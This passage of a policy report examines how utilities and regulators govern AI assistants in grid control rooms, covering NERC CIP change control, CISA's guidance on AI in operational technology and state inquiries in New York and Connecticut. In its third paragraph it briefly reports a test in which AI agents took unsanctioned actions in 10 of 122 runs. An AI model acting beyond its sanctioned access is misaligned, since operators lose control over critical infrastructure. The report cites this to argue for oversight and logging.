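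Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a blog post by the consultant Keirsten Brager, describes two more ways this can happen. A supplier may switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. The people who approve changes may not find out about either. Brager would begin with an inventory of what each tool connects to and who uses it, including tools outside the formal scope of the CIP standards.

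She then applies three of the standards to AI. For CIP-004, on personnel, the company should know which people and software agents have access, and whether an agent can inherit a user's privileges. For CIP-007, on system security, it should ask whether it logs prompts, tool calls and suppliers' actions well enough to reconstruct an incident. For CIP-010, it should identify every change to a model, its instructions, data sources or permissions that can alter the tool's behaviour. These questions come from a consultant and are not NERC rulings, but they fit the purpose of the standards well.

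Brager cites incidents outside the electricity industry to show that the problem is more than theoretical. In one, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. That rate is weak evidence about an assistant that can only read alarms, but it is a good reason to find out what an assistant could do with its current access and how soon anyone would notice an unsanctioned action.

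The ban on cloud services that Kroposki describes gives American control rooms some protection, because a model on the company's own computers changes only when someone installs a new one. But a baseline designed for programs may omit the model file, the assistant's instructions and its index of procedures. For each of these, the company can add to the baseline a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the file does. For a hosted model, the company needs a contract that requires the supplier to give advance notice of changes and keep the old version available.

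The company should then put a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers. If an update introduces a new error in 2% of cases, testing 150 randomly chosen cases will reveal at least one error about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), while testing 20 will do so only a third of the time. Even the larger set would probably miss an error that appears only in ice storms, so the company should also include questions based on past emergencies.

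Operators should also help decide when the assistant is updated. TOP-001 requires companies to let them approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If the assistant counts as one of these tools, an operator facing a storm could postpone an update until the next morning.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* jointly with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries and include the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. Operational technology means computer systems, such as SCADA, that monitor or control physical equipment.

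The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can give operators false information. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. By safety they mean physical safety, so the warning applies more clearly to a switching order for equipment near a crew than to a redispatch that only restores N-1 security, although losing a city's supply can also endanger people.

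The word "make" does not rule out advice, and the guidance lists AI recommendations to operators as a possible use. But it mostly associates the equipment and control layers with predictive machine learning. It typically places language models in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the control systems. Genie's work on outage requests roughly fits this arrangement. A switching adviser that prepares finished orders is harder to defend, especially if operators approve them within seconds, because the language model is then effectively making the decision.

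To counter over-reliance and loss of skill, CISA and its partners recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. They also advise companies to consider first whether an established tool meets the need. For the two parallel lines, an ordinary contingency display might be enough.

The agencies acknowledge that regulators may require a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which may be hard to produce. They also want companies to agree with suppliers and integrators on who is responsible for what. The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court or regulator could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

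### New York's order and Connecticut's petition

State regulators have started by finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file reports on AI twice a year. Walton notes that the inquiry also covers gas and water. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, utilities have 60 days to file the first reports, so the deadline is in mid-November if the period runs from the 17 September vote. National Grid has promised to provide its AI inventory. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

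Utilities in one state must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures, Utility Dive (2026) reports. The state's commission will judge these against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and it said the extent of AI use in the state's utilities was unclear.

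The value of the inventory will depend on how utilities interpret the order's definition of an AI system. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An ordinary optimal power flow recommends a dispatch for an objective that people have set, so a literal-minded utility would have to report solvers that it has used for decades. Another might report only products that their suppliers market as AI. The commission would then receive lists of very different lengths from companies with similar software. (The EU's definition is narrower, because it requires the system to infer how to produce its output, and it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.)

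The order also covers local distribution, which NERC's standards leave out. However, it is addressed to utilities, so it probably does not apply to the separate company that balances New York's grid.

In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents customers, petitioned the state's utility regulator on 13 October 2026 to open a similar review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports that they want utilities to disclose each AI system's purpose, its level of human oversight and the policies that govern it. The proposed review would include storm response, suppliers, and the operation of power plants and the grid. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the petition relies on public statements by Avangrid and Eversource, which own utilities in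 the state, about their adoption of AI. The two officials were asking about the utilities' use of AI, although WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* describes the review as covering the regulator's own use.

The question about human oversight is the most relevant to control rooms. A company could easily answer that an operator approves every action, but a regulator would learn more from the approval times and refusal rates in the company's logs. The petitioners' examples are about forecasting. They say, for instance, that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast. Such errors can affect an operator's decisions, but they are not evidence about assistants built on language models.

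### New rules or existing duties

The case for relying on existing duties is that they apply whatever tool a company uses. A company that leaves the two lines insecure has breached its duty whether the mistake came from an operator, a solver or an assistant. Regulators already have standards, auditors and penalties for this. Rules written for a particular technology can go out of date before they take effect, and the EU postponed its own AI duties less than a week before they were due to apply.

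An opinion article in the trade publication RTO Insider argues that public debate treats AI as a single technology and that regulators who do the same risk "regulating the wrong thing". A tool that forecasts demand and a tool that advises operators on switching equipment need different tests. The article calls advice that is right nine times out of ten an unacceptable risk when an operator is switching equipment.

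Supporters of new rules can answer that duties about results work poorly for rare events. A company might use a weak assistant for ten years, complying with every standard, before an ice storm exposes the weakness. The existing duties also have gaps. None of the North American standards described above clearly requires a company to save the advice an operator saw, CIP-010's baseline can miss a new model, and distribution is outside NERC's jurisdiction.

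Some people who want more AI on the grid also want clearer rules. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy who was giving his personal views in Utility Dive, argues that fragmented federal, state and local oversight subjects American utilities to inconsistent rules and slows adoption. He attributes better grid stability in Denmark and Norway to their alignment of energy, data and industrial policies. He offers no evidence that rules on AI made the difference, and both countries differ from the United States in many other ways. But he is probably right that a utility with customers in several states would prefer a single definition of an AI system.

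A separate body of AI law for control rooms looks unnecessary because the gaps are narrow. NERC could add the model, its instructions and its document index to the items under change control, and require companies to record the advice shown and the operator's response. State regulators could apply the same two requirements to distribution. A company would need some storage, and a few hours of testing for each update. These requirements would not guarantee good advice, but they would let investigators of the 18:09 blackout establish that the operator had read "15 minutes" on the screen and that the search had returned a withdrawn procedure.
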